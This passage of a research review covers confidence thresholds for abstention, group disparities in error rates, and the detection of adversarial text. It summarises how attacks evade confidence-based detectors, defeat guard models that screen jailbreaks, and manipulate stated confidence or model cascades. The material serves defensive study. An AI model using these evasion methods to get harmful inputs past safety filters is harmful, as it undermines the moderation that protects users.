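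Wang and colleagues applied the Clopper–Pearson bound to language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With a 15% error limit on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, Qwen2.5-14B kept 85% of its correct answers, compared with 49% for an earlier method. The average error rate over 100 random splits stayed below the limit, even when only a tenth of the data was used to set the threshold. *SafeGround* (2026) uses the same bound for models that locate buttons and other items on a screen.

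One of Wang and colleagues' comparisons is misleading. They also tried Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler but looser bound that would require 600 error-free examples instead of 59. With the model Vicuna-13B and a limit of 25%, it appeared to keep 92% of correct answers, against 79% for the Clopper–Pearson bound. A looser bound can never allow a more permissive threshold, so the difference probably comes from their scoring, which counts any split as zero if its test error rate exceeds the limit. The tighter bound produces error rates closer to the limit, so they exceed it by chance more often.

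Some researchers still set thresholds without a bound on the true error rate. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) takes the lowest threshold at which accuracy on the validation examples is at least 75%. That is fine for comparing methods, but it leaves no margin for sampling error, so the true accuracy is roughly as likely to be below the target as above it.

### A poor score costs coverage

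The guarantee doesn't depend on how well the score ranks answers, but if wrong answers often get high scores, fewer thresholds pass and the system abstains more. Salem and colleagues' results on the ARC-Challenge science questions show how much coverage can vary under the same 10% limit.

| Model | Error rate without abstaining | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 84.9% | 7.0% |
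| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 69.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.3% | 29.4% | 5.4% |

Gemma's lower accuracy explains only a small part of its low coverage. If every right answer scored higher than every wrong one, Gemma could answer about 86% of the questions at a 10% error rate. The choice of score can matter just as much within one model. When Salem and colleagues replaced Qwen3-4B's maximum-probability score with a probe on its activations, coverage fell from 84.9% to 5.0%.

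Mistakes in the held-out labels can have a similar effect. Flipping 10% of the labels at random made the system too cautious. Qwen3-4B's coverage fell to 8.5% because many right answers then counted as errors. Labels that hide errors would make the system not cautious enough, for example if annotators tend to agree with the model when it is wrong.

### Some groups get more errors than the average

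The overall error rate can be 5% while the rate for some users is much higher. Suppose the filter labels 900 comments in standard English with 3% errors and 100 comments in a dialect with 20% errors. It makes 47 errors in 1,000 comments, or 4.7%, which is within the 5% limit.

Abstaining can widen such gaps. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text on which models learn misleading shortcuts. In natural language inference, for example, a model may learn that a word such as "not" signals a contradiction, and then fail on sentence pairs where it doesn't. Jones and colleagues grouped examples by their combination of correct label and shortcut feature.

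When BERT answered only the half of sentence pairs on which it was most confident, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On toxic comments, where the shortcut was a mention of Christianity, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On photographs of faces, where the model had to recognise hair colour and the shortcut was gender, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets, so an operator who looked only at the average would not have noticed the wider gap or the falls in accuracy.

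To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each prediction a margin, which is its confidence score if the prediction is right and minus that score if it is wrong. A score of zero means complete uncertainty, so abstaining first removes the predictions with margins nearest zero. For most groups, this removes many errors and leaves mostly confident right answers. But if a model has learned a shortcut that fails for a group, many of that group's margins are far below zero, and those confident errors remain. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, abstaining more often steadily improves a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and steadily lowers it if it starts below.

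They also compared the real system with an imaginary one that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers overall but abstains without regard to group. The real system did worse on the worst group. Training the model to minimise its loss on whichever group is doing worst partly remedies this. It made accuracy more equal across groups before any abstention, and abstaining then improved the worst group's accuracy on every dataset. However, it requires group labels, which a developer may not have.

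### How much a model can answer in African languages

Coverage can be very low in some languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters in English and 16 African languages. The main dataset has 500 multiple-choice exam questions per language, professionally translated from English. Across seven models, the maximum-probability score had an AUROC of 0.82 in English but 0.60 in the African languages.

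Grimbly then measured how many questions a model could answer in an African language without exceeding its own English error rate. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, gets 82% of the English questions right, so at most 18% of its answers may be wrong. On average, the seven models could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. If their confidence scores had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, they could have answered 50.8%, so low accuracy and poor ranking each account for about half of the lost coverage. The 7.6% is optimistic because Grimbly chose the thresholds using the correct answers. A threshold with a guaranteed error rate would need an extra margin, which would reduce coverage further.

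Calibrating the scores with Platt scaling in each language lowered the ECE from 43 points to about 5, but left coverage at 7.5% because it did not change the order of the scores. Larger models did not close the gap between English and the African languages. Accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages.

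The poor ranking doesn't prove that the models judge their own answers less well in these languages. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched that in the African languages, the difference in AUROC almost disappeared, because the models also rank their answers poorly on hard English questions. Most of the difference remained when the comparison used questions of equal difficulty in English, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages, so the cause remains unclear. Whatever the cause, confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones less well in these languages. Machine translation into English helped somewhat, raising accuracy by 9 points and AUROC by 0.06 for the eight models below 32 billion parameters.

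Grimbly also cites a 2026 study by Yao and colleagues, which found that a single confidence threshold accepts English requests more often than requests in other languages.

### A separate guarantee for each group

An operator can set a threshold for each group, but every group needs its own labelled examples. With five groups, a 5% limit on each group's error rate and 95% confidence that all five guarantees hold at once, each group needs at least 90 accepted examples, with no errors among them.

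Salem and colleagues' method, from July 2026, arranges groups in a tree, with all inputs at the top and smaller groups below. It sets a threshold for each group and divides δ by the number of groups. The system first checks a new question against the threshold of its most specific group. If the question fails, or the group has too few examples to have a threshold, the system tries the next larger group. The system tends to answer easy questions at the lower levels, so the method sets each higher threshold using only the questions that remain.

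On ARC-Challenge, this reduced the number of splits with an error rate above 10% to zero out of 500 for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. But coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama. The error rates were only about 2%, far below the 10% limit, so the models could have answered many more questions and stayed within it. Gemma answered just 8.4% of the questions.

Salem and colleagues used the model's own confidence to sort the questions in this test into easy, medium and hard groups. The results therefore don't show how well the method would protect speakers of different dialects. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam dataset with real subject groups, the models answered almost no questions under the 10% limit.

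Another experiment shows why the mix of groups matters even if only the average error rate is of interest. Salem and colleagues set a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. Qwen's error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials and Llama's in 32%. When they used another model's confidence to define difficulty, the figures were 31% and 36% respectively. Setting a separate threshold for each level of difficulty reduced the figures to between 0% and 2%, without the tree or the division of δ.

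### When the inputs change

The guarantee holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the held-out examples and the system stays the same. Even a new prompt can invalidate it. When Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with a standard prompt and then switched to a step-by-step reasoning prompt, the error rate rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. Resetting the threshold on answers to the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7% but cut coverage from 67.4% to 36.0%.

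A new kind of question likewise requires new labels. To limit the error rate to 10% with 95% confidence, the bound requires at least 29 accepted examples, so 25 labelled questions from the new source were too few to allow any answers. Llama could answer 27.7% of questions with 50 labelled questions and 70.4% with 500.

A different approach is to build a score that falls when an input looks unfamiliar. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, who works at the company Reexpress AI, changes the softmax formula by replacing e^z with

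(2 + q)^(d × z)

Here z is a label's logit. The number q counts how many of the nearest training examples in a row, starting from the closest, have a true label and a model prediction that both match the model's prediction for the new input. The number d falls from 1 to 0 as the distance to the nearest training example grows. With two labels and a logit difference of 2.2, ordinary softmax gives 0.90. The new formula gives 0.82 if d is 1 but the nearest training example doesn't match, and 0.50 if the input is further from the training data than any held-out example. The full method also requires a minimum similarity and sets a threshold for each label.

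Schmaltz trained the new score on film reviews and tested it on social media posts, aiming for 95% accuracy. The table compares it with ordinary softmax and with a Bayesian final layer, which allows for uncertainty in its weights. The models were Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and the larger Mixtral 8x7B.

| Model and score | Reviews answered | Accuracy | Posts answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, softmax | 98% | 93% | 96% | 78% |
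| Phi-3.5, Bayesian layer | 82% | 99% | 7% | 94% |
| Phi-3.5, new score | 68% | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Mixtral, softmax | 100% | 93% | 99% | 68% |
| Mixtral, Bayesian layer | 87% | 99% | 12% | 96% |
| Mixtral, new score | 74% | 99% | 2% | 95% |

The new score avoids errors on the posts by rejecting nearly all of them. With Mixtral, the Bayesian layer classified six times as many posts as the new score at a similar accuracy, but only 79% of its negative labels were correct, compared with 95% for the new score. The softmax results may look worse than they should because the prompt introduced every post as a film review.

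None of these scores guarantees an error rate for the posts, and Schmaltz acknowledges that no method can stay calibrated under every possible shift. An operator can use such a score to detect that the inputs have changed and to prevent many errors in the meantime, but still needs labels for the new inputs to answer a useful share of them with a known error rate.

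## Do adversarial inputs show up as low confidence?

Many adversarial inputs do get low confidence, but largely because common attack programs stop as soon as the model mislabels the text. A program that keeps searching can often find a text that the model mislabels with high confidence, and the maximum-probability score then catches far fewer attacks. When attacks are rare, most of the alarms from even a fairly good detector are false.

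### Why a successful attack may score low

Most programs that attack text classifiers work by trial and error. PWWS, for example, looks up synonyms for each word and picks the one that most reduces the model's confidence in the correct label. It replaces the most influential words first and stops when the predicted label changes. The altered text therefore tends to lie just past the decision boundary, where the model assigns similar probabilities to two labels.

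*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which RoBERTa labelled "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with a probability of 99.9%. When the PWWS attack changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", the label became negative, but with a probability of only 56.3%.

The odd wording may also lower the confidence score. Mozes and colleagues found that the words PWWS put into film reviews were typically about twelve times rarer in the training data than the words they replaced. But unfamiliar inputs don't always get low scores. For example, the digit reader gave random noise a score of 91%.

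### LM-TOAST against five attacks

Chen and colleagues tested this with the toxic-comment filter and 1,000 successful attacks from each of five programs. PWWS and BERT-Attack replace words, HotFlip changes characters, and TextBugger does both. ROCKET comes from an earlier paper in which Chen and others questioned whether attacks need to be hard to notice. The table shows how well the plain maximum-probability score and LM-TOAST separated ordinary comments from adversarial ones.

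| Attack | AUROC, plain | AUROC, LM-TOAST | Confidence gap, plain | Confidence gap, LM-TOAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 74.91 | 84.64 | 15.66 | 42.66 |
| TextBugger | 79.11 | 86.01 | 17.68 | 45.75 |
| BERT-Attack | 81.13 | 84.59 | 21.57 | 45.08 |
| HotFlip | 83.54 | 87.96 | 19.01 | 49.56 |
| ROCKET | 77.23 | 85.83 | 14.24 | 42.78 |

LM-TOAST raised the AUROC by 6.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for separating right answers from wrong ones on the same kind of comments. Temperature scaling left the AUROC unchanged, as it always does with two labels, and label smoothing lowered it by 4 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues also mixed the attacks with 1,000 ordinary comments and flagged everything with confidence below a threshold. LM-TOAST had the best macro F1 at every threshold they tried.

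The attacks targeted only the label, so these results are for an attacker who doesn't know about LM-TOAST.

LM-TOAST may also have had an advantage because it trains on altered copies of texts that the model got wrong, and some of the alterations resemble these attacks. The synonyms in the copies come from WordNet, the same dictionary that PWWS uses, and the AUROC rose most on PWWS. Training pushes the confidence score of each copy towards that of its original, which should be low, so the model may have learned to give low confidence to odd wording in general. That would help detect attacks, but it would also lower the scores of ordinary texts written in an unusual way.

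This can't be the whole explanation, because BERT-Attack also replaces words and had the smallest gain. Repeating the test without the altered copies would show how much they matter. Chen and colleagues removed them in one experiment, but only for sentiment analysis and without attacks.

The LM-TOAST paper also describes attacking "a well-trained T5 model", which suggests that every method was tested on the same set of adversarial comments. LM-TOAST trains its own copy of T5, and some comments that fool one copy may not fool another. In that case, the result partly measures how LM-TOAST responds to altered wording in general, including when the attack fails.

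### Attacks that continue past the boundary

Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, suspected that detectors were mostly recognising texts near the decision boundary. They changed four attack programs to keep searching until the wrong label had a probability of at least 0.9, or 0.7 for natural language inference. They called the resulting texts far-boundary examples, and chose the thresholds so that these texts had about the same average score as ordinary ones.

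The longer search did little more damage to the texts' meaning than the usual attacks. Human raters scored how well the altered film-review sentences kept their original meaning on a scale from 1 to 5. The far-boundary versions scored 3.90, compared with 3.96 for the usual attacks.

Far-boundary attacks weakened the maximum-probability score much more. Yin and colleagues set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary texts. On the film-review sentences, the score detected 64.0% of the usual attacks by TextFooler, another program that replaces words, but only 31.2% of the far-boundary ones. For character-altering attacks on natural language inference, detection fell from 22.5% of the usual attacks to 10.2% of the far-boundary ones, about what flagging 10% of all texts at random would catch.

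The AUROC fell less, from 88.0 to 81.9 for TextFooler on film reviews. This may be because the search stops soon after the model's confidence reaches 0.9, while many ordinary sentences score well above that. An attacker who set a higher limit could probably reduce the AUROC further.

### Looking for other signs of tampering

Several detectors use signals other than low confidence. Mozes and colleagues' method replaces rare words with more common ones of similar meaning and checks how far the model's confidence in its original prediction falls. In the romantic comedy example, it restores "smart" and "sweet", and the probability of "negative" drops from 56.3% to about 0.1%, which is large enough to suggest tampering. With RoBERTa, the method caught 76% to 92% of attacks on full-length film reviews while flagging 9.3% of ordinary reviews. On single sentences, it caught 57% to 75% of attacks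 and flagged 11.4% of ordinary sentences. It isn't designed for attacks that change characters instead of whole words.

Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, replace words at random instead. They reason that an attack depends on a particular combination of words, so disrupting that combination should undo the attack. In a first test with a small news classifier, they hid 40% of the words. Accuracy on ordinary stories stayed above 90%, and about half of the adversarial stories returned to their correct labels.

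Their full method makes 25 randomly altered versions of a text, adds up the model's outputs for them, and flags the text if the combined label differs from the original one. With BERT on film reviews, the method averaged an F1 of 96.5 over five attacks, compared with 91.8 for a method that replaces rare words. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct.

**Density of activations.** Another approach checks whether the model's internal representation of a text resembles those of its training examples. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) fit a bell-shaped distribution to the activations just before the output, using the training examples of each class. A new text is suspicious if its activations are improbable under the distribution for the class the model predicts. BERT produces 768 numbers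 per text, too many for a reliable fit, so the method first compresses them and leaves out unusual training examples.

The density method had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model, but the main comparison did not include the maximum-probability score. Yin and colleagues included that score in their tests with BERT, and it had a higher AUROC than the density method in 11 of 16 comparisons on the usual attacks. They suggest that the density method may just be approximating the softmax probabilities.

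*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that doesn't assume activations follow a bell shape. It makes thousands of random straight cuts through the space of activations and averages the share of training examples that fall on the same side as the new text. The average is low if the text lies at the edge of its class. Over nine attacks and three datasets, the AUROC was 92.0 with BERT and 93.4 with RoBERTa, against about 90 for the bell-shaped fit. However, when set to catch 90% of attacks, the method wrongly flagged 32% of ordinary texts with BERT and 29% with RoBERTa. On short film-review sentences, the false-alarm rate ranged from under 10% to over 70% depending on the attack.

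Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a model on each run, can also show why the model is unsure. Suppose a comment gets an average probability of 50% for "toxic". Every run may have given 50% because the comment is borderline, or half the runs may have given 99% and the other half 1% because nothing in the training data shows whether it is toxic.

The entropy of the average prediction, a standard measure of uncertainty, is 1 bit for both comments. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual runs, which leaves 0 bits for the borderline comment and 0.92 bits for the one on which the runs disagree. Mutual information should therefore cause fewer false alarms on comments that are merely ambiguous.

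Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compared entropy and mutual information on photographs of cats and dogs. Against an attack that refines its changes step by step, entropy had an AUROC of 0.07, so the model was usually more confident on the adversarial photographs than on the ordinary ones. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.73.

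But mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the average prediction. If that prediction is 99%, mutual information is at most 0.08 bits, so an attack that makes the model very confident also limits how large this warning sign can be.

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection*, built a detector around a network trained to abstain. With the threshold set to reject 10% of ordinary images, it detected every high-confidence attack on handwritten digits but only 56% of those on CIFAR-10 photographs. These two studies used only images, so neither shows how well the methods work on text.

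### How ADDMU combines two kinds of uncertainty

Yin and colleagues' detector, ADDMU, measures both disagreement between runs and sensitivity to changes in the text.

1. **Model uncertainty.** It runs the text 10 times with a random 20% of the network's units switched off and measures how much the label probabilities vary. Smith and Gal show that this variance approximates mutual information.
2. **Data uncertainty.** It makes 100 copies of the text with 10% to 40% of the tokens hidden, and averages how far the probability of the original label falls short of 1.
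3. **Combination.** For each measure, it finds the share of ordinary texts that are at least as uncertain. It multiplies the two shares and flags the texts with the smallest products.

If 5% of ordinary texts have at least as much model uncertainty as the text being tested, and 10% have at least as much data uncertainty, the product of the two shares is 0.005. Shares of 50% and 1% give the same product, so one very unusual measurement can be enough to flag a text.

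The table shows the percentage of TextFooler attacks on BERT that each detector caught while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary texts. "Near" attacks stopped when the label changed, and "far" attacks continued. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, AG News contains news stories in four categories, and SNLI contains sentence pairs for natural language inference. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under GPT-2, a separate language model.

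| Detector | SST-2, near | SST-2, far | AG News, near | AG News, far | SNLI, near | SNLI, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 64.0 | 31.2 | 95.2 | 82.0 | 56.7 | 26.8 |
| Density of activations | 62.9 | 31.9 | 96.0 | 71.9 | 46.3 | 43.1 |
| Replacing rare words | 62.9 | 61.8 | 83.0 | 84.8 | 48.5 | 52.1 |
| Perplexity | 31.2 | 41.9 | 76.1 | 83.3 | 40.2 | 44.1 |
| ADDMU | 67.1 | 62.0 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 68.9 | 53.6 |

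ADDMU caught the most attacks in every column. Yin and colleagues report that, across all their tests, its AUROC was higher than that of earlier methods by 3.6 points on near-boundary attacks and 6.0 points on far-boundary ones. Replacing rare words did almost as well against far-boundary attacks on SST-2 and SNLI. But against BAE, which uses BERT to choose new words, rare-word replacement caught only 20.4% of far-boundary attacks on SST-2, while ADDMU caught 51.4%.

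Perplexity detected more of the far-boundary attacks than the near-boundary ones on all three datasets. This is probably because the longer search has to make more changes, or stranger ones, which raise the model's confidence but make the text look less natural. That can help detectors that examine the wording, but not the maximum-probability score.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards ADDMU, because Yin and colleagues tuned its settings on adversarial examples but used the published settings for the density and rare-word methods. ADDMU needs about 110 extra runs of the model per text, or 35 for sentence pairs, whereas the maximum-probability score needs none.

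They describe the older detectors as worse than random guessing on far-boundary attacks, which is too harsh. They compare F1 scores with 50, the score of a coin toss that flags half of all texts. A detector that flags a random 10% of texts would have an F1 of about 17, while the density method had 45 against TextFooler on SST-2. Its AUROC there was 81.5, compared with 50 for random guessing.

Some of the attacks that ADDMU missed had changed the true sentiment of the text, so the model was right to change its label. When people relabelled film-review sentences altered by BAE, they found that the true sentiment had changed in 60% of those ADDMU missed, but in only 14% of those it caught. In one example, BAE changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen". ADDMU caught 46% of these attacks. If the relabelled sentences are representative, leaving out the ones that changed sentiment would raise that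 to about 65%.

### Most flagged messages are not attacks

Suppose a website receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are adversarial. Its detector catches 70% of attacks and wrongly flags 15% of ordinary messages. The detector therefore flags 70 attacks and 1,485 ordinary messages, so only 4.5% of the flagged messages are attacks.

This detector is about as good as LM-TOAST. Its AUROC would be about 86, LM-TOAST's average over the five attacks, if the scores of ordinary and adversarial messages followed bell curves of equal width. It looks much better on a test set with equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial texts, like those Yin and colleagues used, because 82% of its flags would be correct. Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on how common attacks are, so a high F1 on a balanced set is weak evidence of how well a detector would work on a website where one message in a hundred is an attack.

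The better detectors have the same problem. In ADDMU's best result in the table, it catches 99.2% of attacks on news stories with 10% false alarms. At those rates it would flag 1,089 messages, of which 99 (9%) would be attacks. Colombo and colleagues' detector, which catches 90% of attacks with 29% false alarms, would flag almost 3,000 messages, of which 3% would be attacks.

For half the flags to be correct while the detector still catches 70 attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.7%, far below the 10% used in most of these experiments. A stricter threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but misses more attacks. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the detector in the example would catch about 19 attacks at a 0.7% false-alarm rate and still flag 70 ordinary messages.

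It is therefore reasonable to have a moderator check a message with a low score, but not to block its writer on that basis. The check is especially worthwhile because the filter is also more likely to have mislabelled the ordinary messages it flags. Looking at several messages from one account might help, because many attack programs try hundreds of versions of a text before one works (Colombo and colleagues report an average of about 800). However, someone who writes in an unusual dialect would also get repeated flags, and an attacker with a copy of the model can test versions in private.

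### Models that screen prompts and replies

Chatbots often rely on guard models, which are language models that label a user's prompt or the chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. Adversarial inputs to guard models include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a chatbot to break its safety rules. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets, using the probabilities of the two labels as confidence scores.

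All nine guard models were poorly calibrated. The lowest average ECE was 14.4 points for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4 points for replies (MD-Judge). Several models gave most of their answers a confidence above 90%. Calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the reply. On replies to jailbreaks, Meta's Llama-Guard had an ECE of 10.5 points when Llama 2 wrote the reply and 49.4 points when Solar did.

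WildGuard seems to have been underconfident on jailbreak prompts, where it had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9 points. At that F1, at most about 13% of its answers can be wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 13 points of the ECE. If both figures are correct, most of the rest must come from answers that were right more often than their scores implied. The jailbreaks may have lowered WildGuard's confidence without changing the labels it gave, though Liu and colleagues treat the high ECE as a sign that its predictions are unreliable.

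A confidence threshold might then pick out jailbreaks, but Liu and colleagues measured calibration and accuracy. They didn't measure whether jailbreaks get lower confidence scores than ordinary prompts, or whether missed jailbreaks get lower scores than caught ones.

Their other tests show that a guard model's score can depend on things that should not affect it. Llama-Guard gave a blank prompt a 75.5% probability of being safe, but gave the single word "unsafe" only 18.2%. Llama-Guard3, a later version, was supposed to judge only the reply, but it gave blank replies an average 62.9% probability of being safe after harmless prompts and 16.4% after harmful ones.

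Correcting the scores helped only a little. Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE for replies in eight of the nine models, by at most 3.3 points. For prompts, Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which divides each label's probability by the probability the model gives that label on a blank input. This method needs no labelled examples and lowered ECE by up to 3 points in five of six models, but it raised WildGuard's from 14.4 to 24.1.

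These guard models all date from 2024 or earlier. Before setting a threshold on a newer one, an operator should test it on recent jailbreaks and measure both how well its scores rank them and how well the scores are calibrated.

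## What happens when an attacker targets the confidence score?

An attacker who knows that a system relies on a confidence score can try to control the score as well as the label. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. Most of the detectors described above were tested only against non-adaptive attacks.

### Ten image detectors that failed

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors of adversarial images, taken from seven papers, against three attackers: one who didn't know about the detector, one who knew what kind of detector it was but had no copy, and one who had a full copy. Even against the attacker who didn't know about the detector, six of the ten did much worse than their papers had reported. The attacker with a full copy defeated all ten, and on small colour photographs the altered images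 looked the same as the originals.

One detector was a network trained to recognise altered images. It caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker didn't try to evade it. An attacker with a full copy of the detector succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger. Keeping the detector secret hardly helped, since an attacker without a copy still succeeded 98% of the time.

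The detector that was hardest to evade measured disagreement between randomised runs of the network, as ADDMU does for text. It caught 95% of attacks on the photographs when the attacker ignored it, and still caught 60% of the images altered by Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They then realised that this attack was poorly suited to the defence, and a better one succeeded 98% of the time. Its changes to the photographs were about five times as large as those needed to fool an undefended network, but people still couldn't see them. If they had stopped after the first attack, the defence would have looked moderately strong.

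### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

A detector can reject a suspicious input without working out its correct label. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this at most doubles the size of attack a defence can withstand, compared with having to classify every input correctly.

A classifier is robust at distance ε on an input if it correctly labels that input and every altered version within ε of it. A detector is robust at distance ε if it accepts and correctly labels the original input, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Tramèr's proof turns a detector that is robust at ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2. An attacker may have moved the classifier's input by up to ε/2.

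1. It runs the detector. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier outputs the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and outputs the label of that one.

The search always finds an input that the detector accepts, because the unaltered original is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. Within that distance the detector never accepts an input that the classifier mislabels, so the classifier's answer is right.

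For text, the distance could be the number of words changed. A detector that nobody can beat by changing four words would give a classifier that nobody can beat by changing two. This classifier would be impractical because it has to search the possible two-word changes, and a 50-word comment with a 30,000-word vocabulary allows about a trillion of them.

Tramèr used the result to check how plausible published claims were. One detector was reported to be 75% accurate against attacks of size 2.9 on small photographs, counting rejected attacks as successes. That would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy against attacks of size 1.45, but the best known classifier reached only 30%. The claims for 12 of 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any known, although the margin was sometimes small (7% against 5% in one case). Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the papers tested only fixed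 attacks.

The theorem doesn't show that these claims are false. Perhaps unlimited computation makes robust classification much easier, although Tramèr cites evidence that the bottleneck is training data. The proof also needs a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two inputs is never more than the distance through a third. Many attacks on text replace words with synonyms, which can violate this condition. For example, "bright" can replace "clever" and "shiny" can replace "bright", but "shiny" can't replace "clever". Finally, the theorem is about detectors that no attack of a given size can beat, but a detector that catches some attacks and makes the rest harder can still be useful.

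### A text defence that did better

Wang and colleagues built a text detector that replaces words at random and takes a vote. In a harder test than most, they let five attack programs target a small news classifier and the detector together. Accuracy averaged 84.8%, compared with 86.0% when the programs targeted only the classifier. With the rare-word method of Mozes and colleagues, accuracy fell from 77.1% to 47.6% in the same test, and with no defence it was below 40%. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker can get round the rare-word method by using common words, and that random replacements make it hard for a program to identify which changes are helping.

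The test was fairly weak. It used one small model and one dataset, and the five programs were existing ones, not designed for a system whose answers vary from one run to the next. The random detector that Carlini and Wagner tested also seemed to resist attack until they designed one for its randomness. The result is also surprisingly good. The accuracy figures are for the corrected labels, so Wang and colleagues are in effect reporting a classifier whose accuracy falls only about 6 points under attack, from 91.3% on ordinary stories. An operator would need a much stronger test before relying on that result.

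### What the attacker gains

An attacker may want the score to be higher or lower, depending on what the system does with it.

| Use of the score | High score on a wrong answer | Low score on a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | The system releases the error | The system withholds a good answer |
| Attack detection | The attack goes unnoticed | An ordinary input causes a false alarm |
| Cascade | The small model's error stands | The large model runs for nothing |

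Someone posting an insult wants the filter to label it "benign" with a high confidence score, and Yin and colleagues' far-boundary attacks achieved this. Someone trying to overwhelm the moderators wants as many comments as possible to get low scores. A threshold with a statistical guarantee doesn't prevent either attack, because the guarantee doesn't hold when an attacker chooses the inputs.

### Lowering the confidence a model states

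*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) studies attackers who see only a model's text and want to lower the confidence it states. The attackers could alter the question, the model's standing instructions or the worked example in its prompt.

Adding text to Llama-3-8B's instructions caused the largest reduction in average confidence, about 30 points, but the reduction averaged 10 points across all tests of that attack on the model. For the larger GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, altered questions lowered average confidence by only 4 to 7 points. Confidence fell on 27% to 47% of the questions, and on those it fell by an average of 11 to 14 points. A fall from 85% to 72% would make a system with a 75% threshold withhold its answer.

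The attacks also changed many answers, including 13% to 27% of the answers that GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B had originally got right. For smaller models the figure reached 100% in some tests, but at least one of these tests seems to involve very few questions. When Llama-3-8B reasoned step by step about common misconceptions, the four attacks on its questions changed 14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 100% of its right answers. These are all multiples of one-seventh, so the model may have originally got only seven questions right.

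The results for random words are more worrying for anyone using a threshold. Adding random words to Llama-3-8B's instructions lowered its average confidence by only 0.3 points but made 45% of its right answers wrong, compared with 56% for words chosen to lower confidence. Since average confidence hardly moved, many of the new errors probably kept high scores, so an attacker can get errors past a threshold without raising the score.

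Obadinma and Zhu found something similar with existing adversarial film reviews, which reduced accuracy but lowered stated confidence by at most 5%. A useful confidence score should fall when the answers get worse, so this small drop is a weakness for abstention or attack detection, although they describe it as robustness.

Most of the common defences tested in the study were ineffective or made things worse. The attacks were designed only to lower confidence, so the study doesn't show how easily an attacker could raise it. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more stable.

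### Making a cascade less accurate or more expensive

A cascade gives an attacker two more targets, the small model and the rule that decides when to defer. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) attacked both at once by adding text to the input. In their cascades, a separate small language model scores each answer. They tested 33 configurations built from 12 models. In the main tests, the attacker had full access to the small model and the scoring model.

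The attacks cut accuracy by up to 84.6% and raised token cost by up to 148.9%. These are relative changes (a fall from 78% to 19.5% counts as a 75% cut), and the two maximums come from different settings of the attack. The table shows the two extreme settings on three classification datasets. Cost is the average token cost per input.

| Dataset | No attack | Attack on accuracy | Attack on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
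| News headlines | 78.0%, cost 13.4 | 23.0%, cost 7.3 | 63.0%, cost 22.5 |
| Legal sentences | 71.0%, cost 14.1 | 21.0%, cost 4.8 | 67.5%, cost 19.5 |
| News stories | 78.0%, cost 17.4 | 19.5%, cost 5.8 | 70.5%, cost 24.2 |

The attack on accuracy makes the cascade cheaper, because the small model's wrong answers get high scores and the input never reaches the large model. The attack on cost makes the cascade send nearly every input to the large model, which then corrects many of the errors. An attacker can also choose an intermediate setting that does some damage of both kinds. On the headlines, one such setting lowered accuracy to about 43% and raised cost by 19%.

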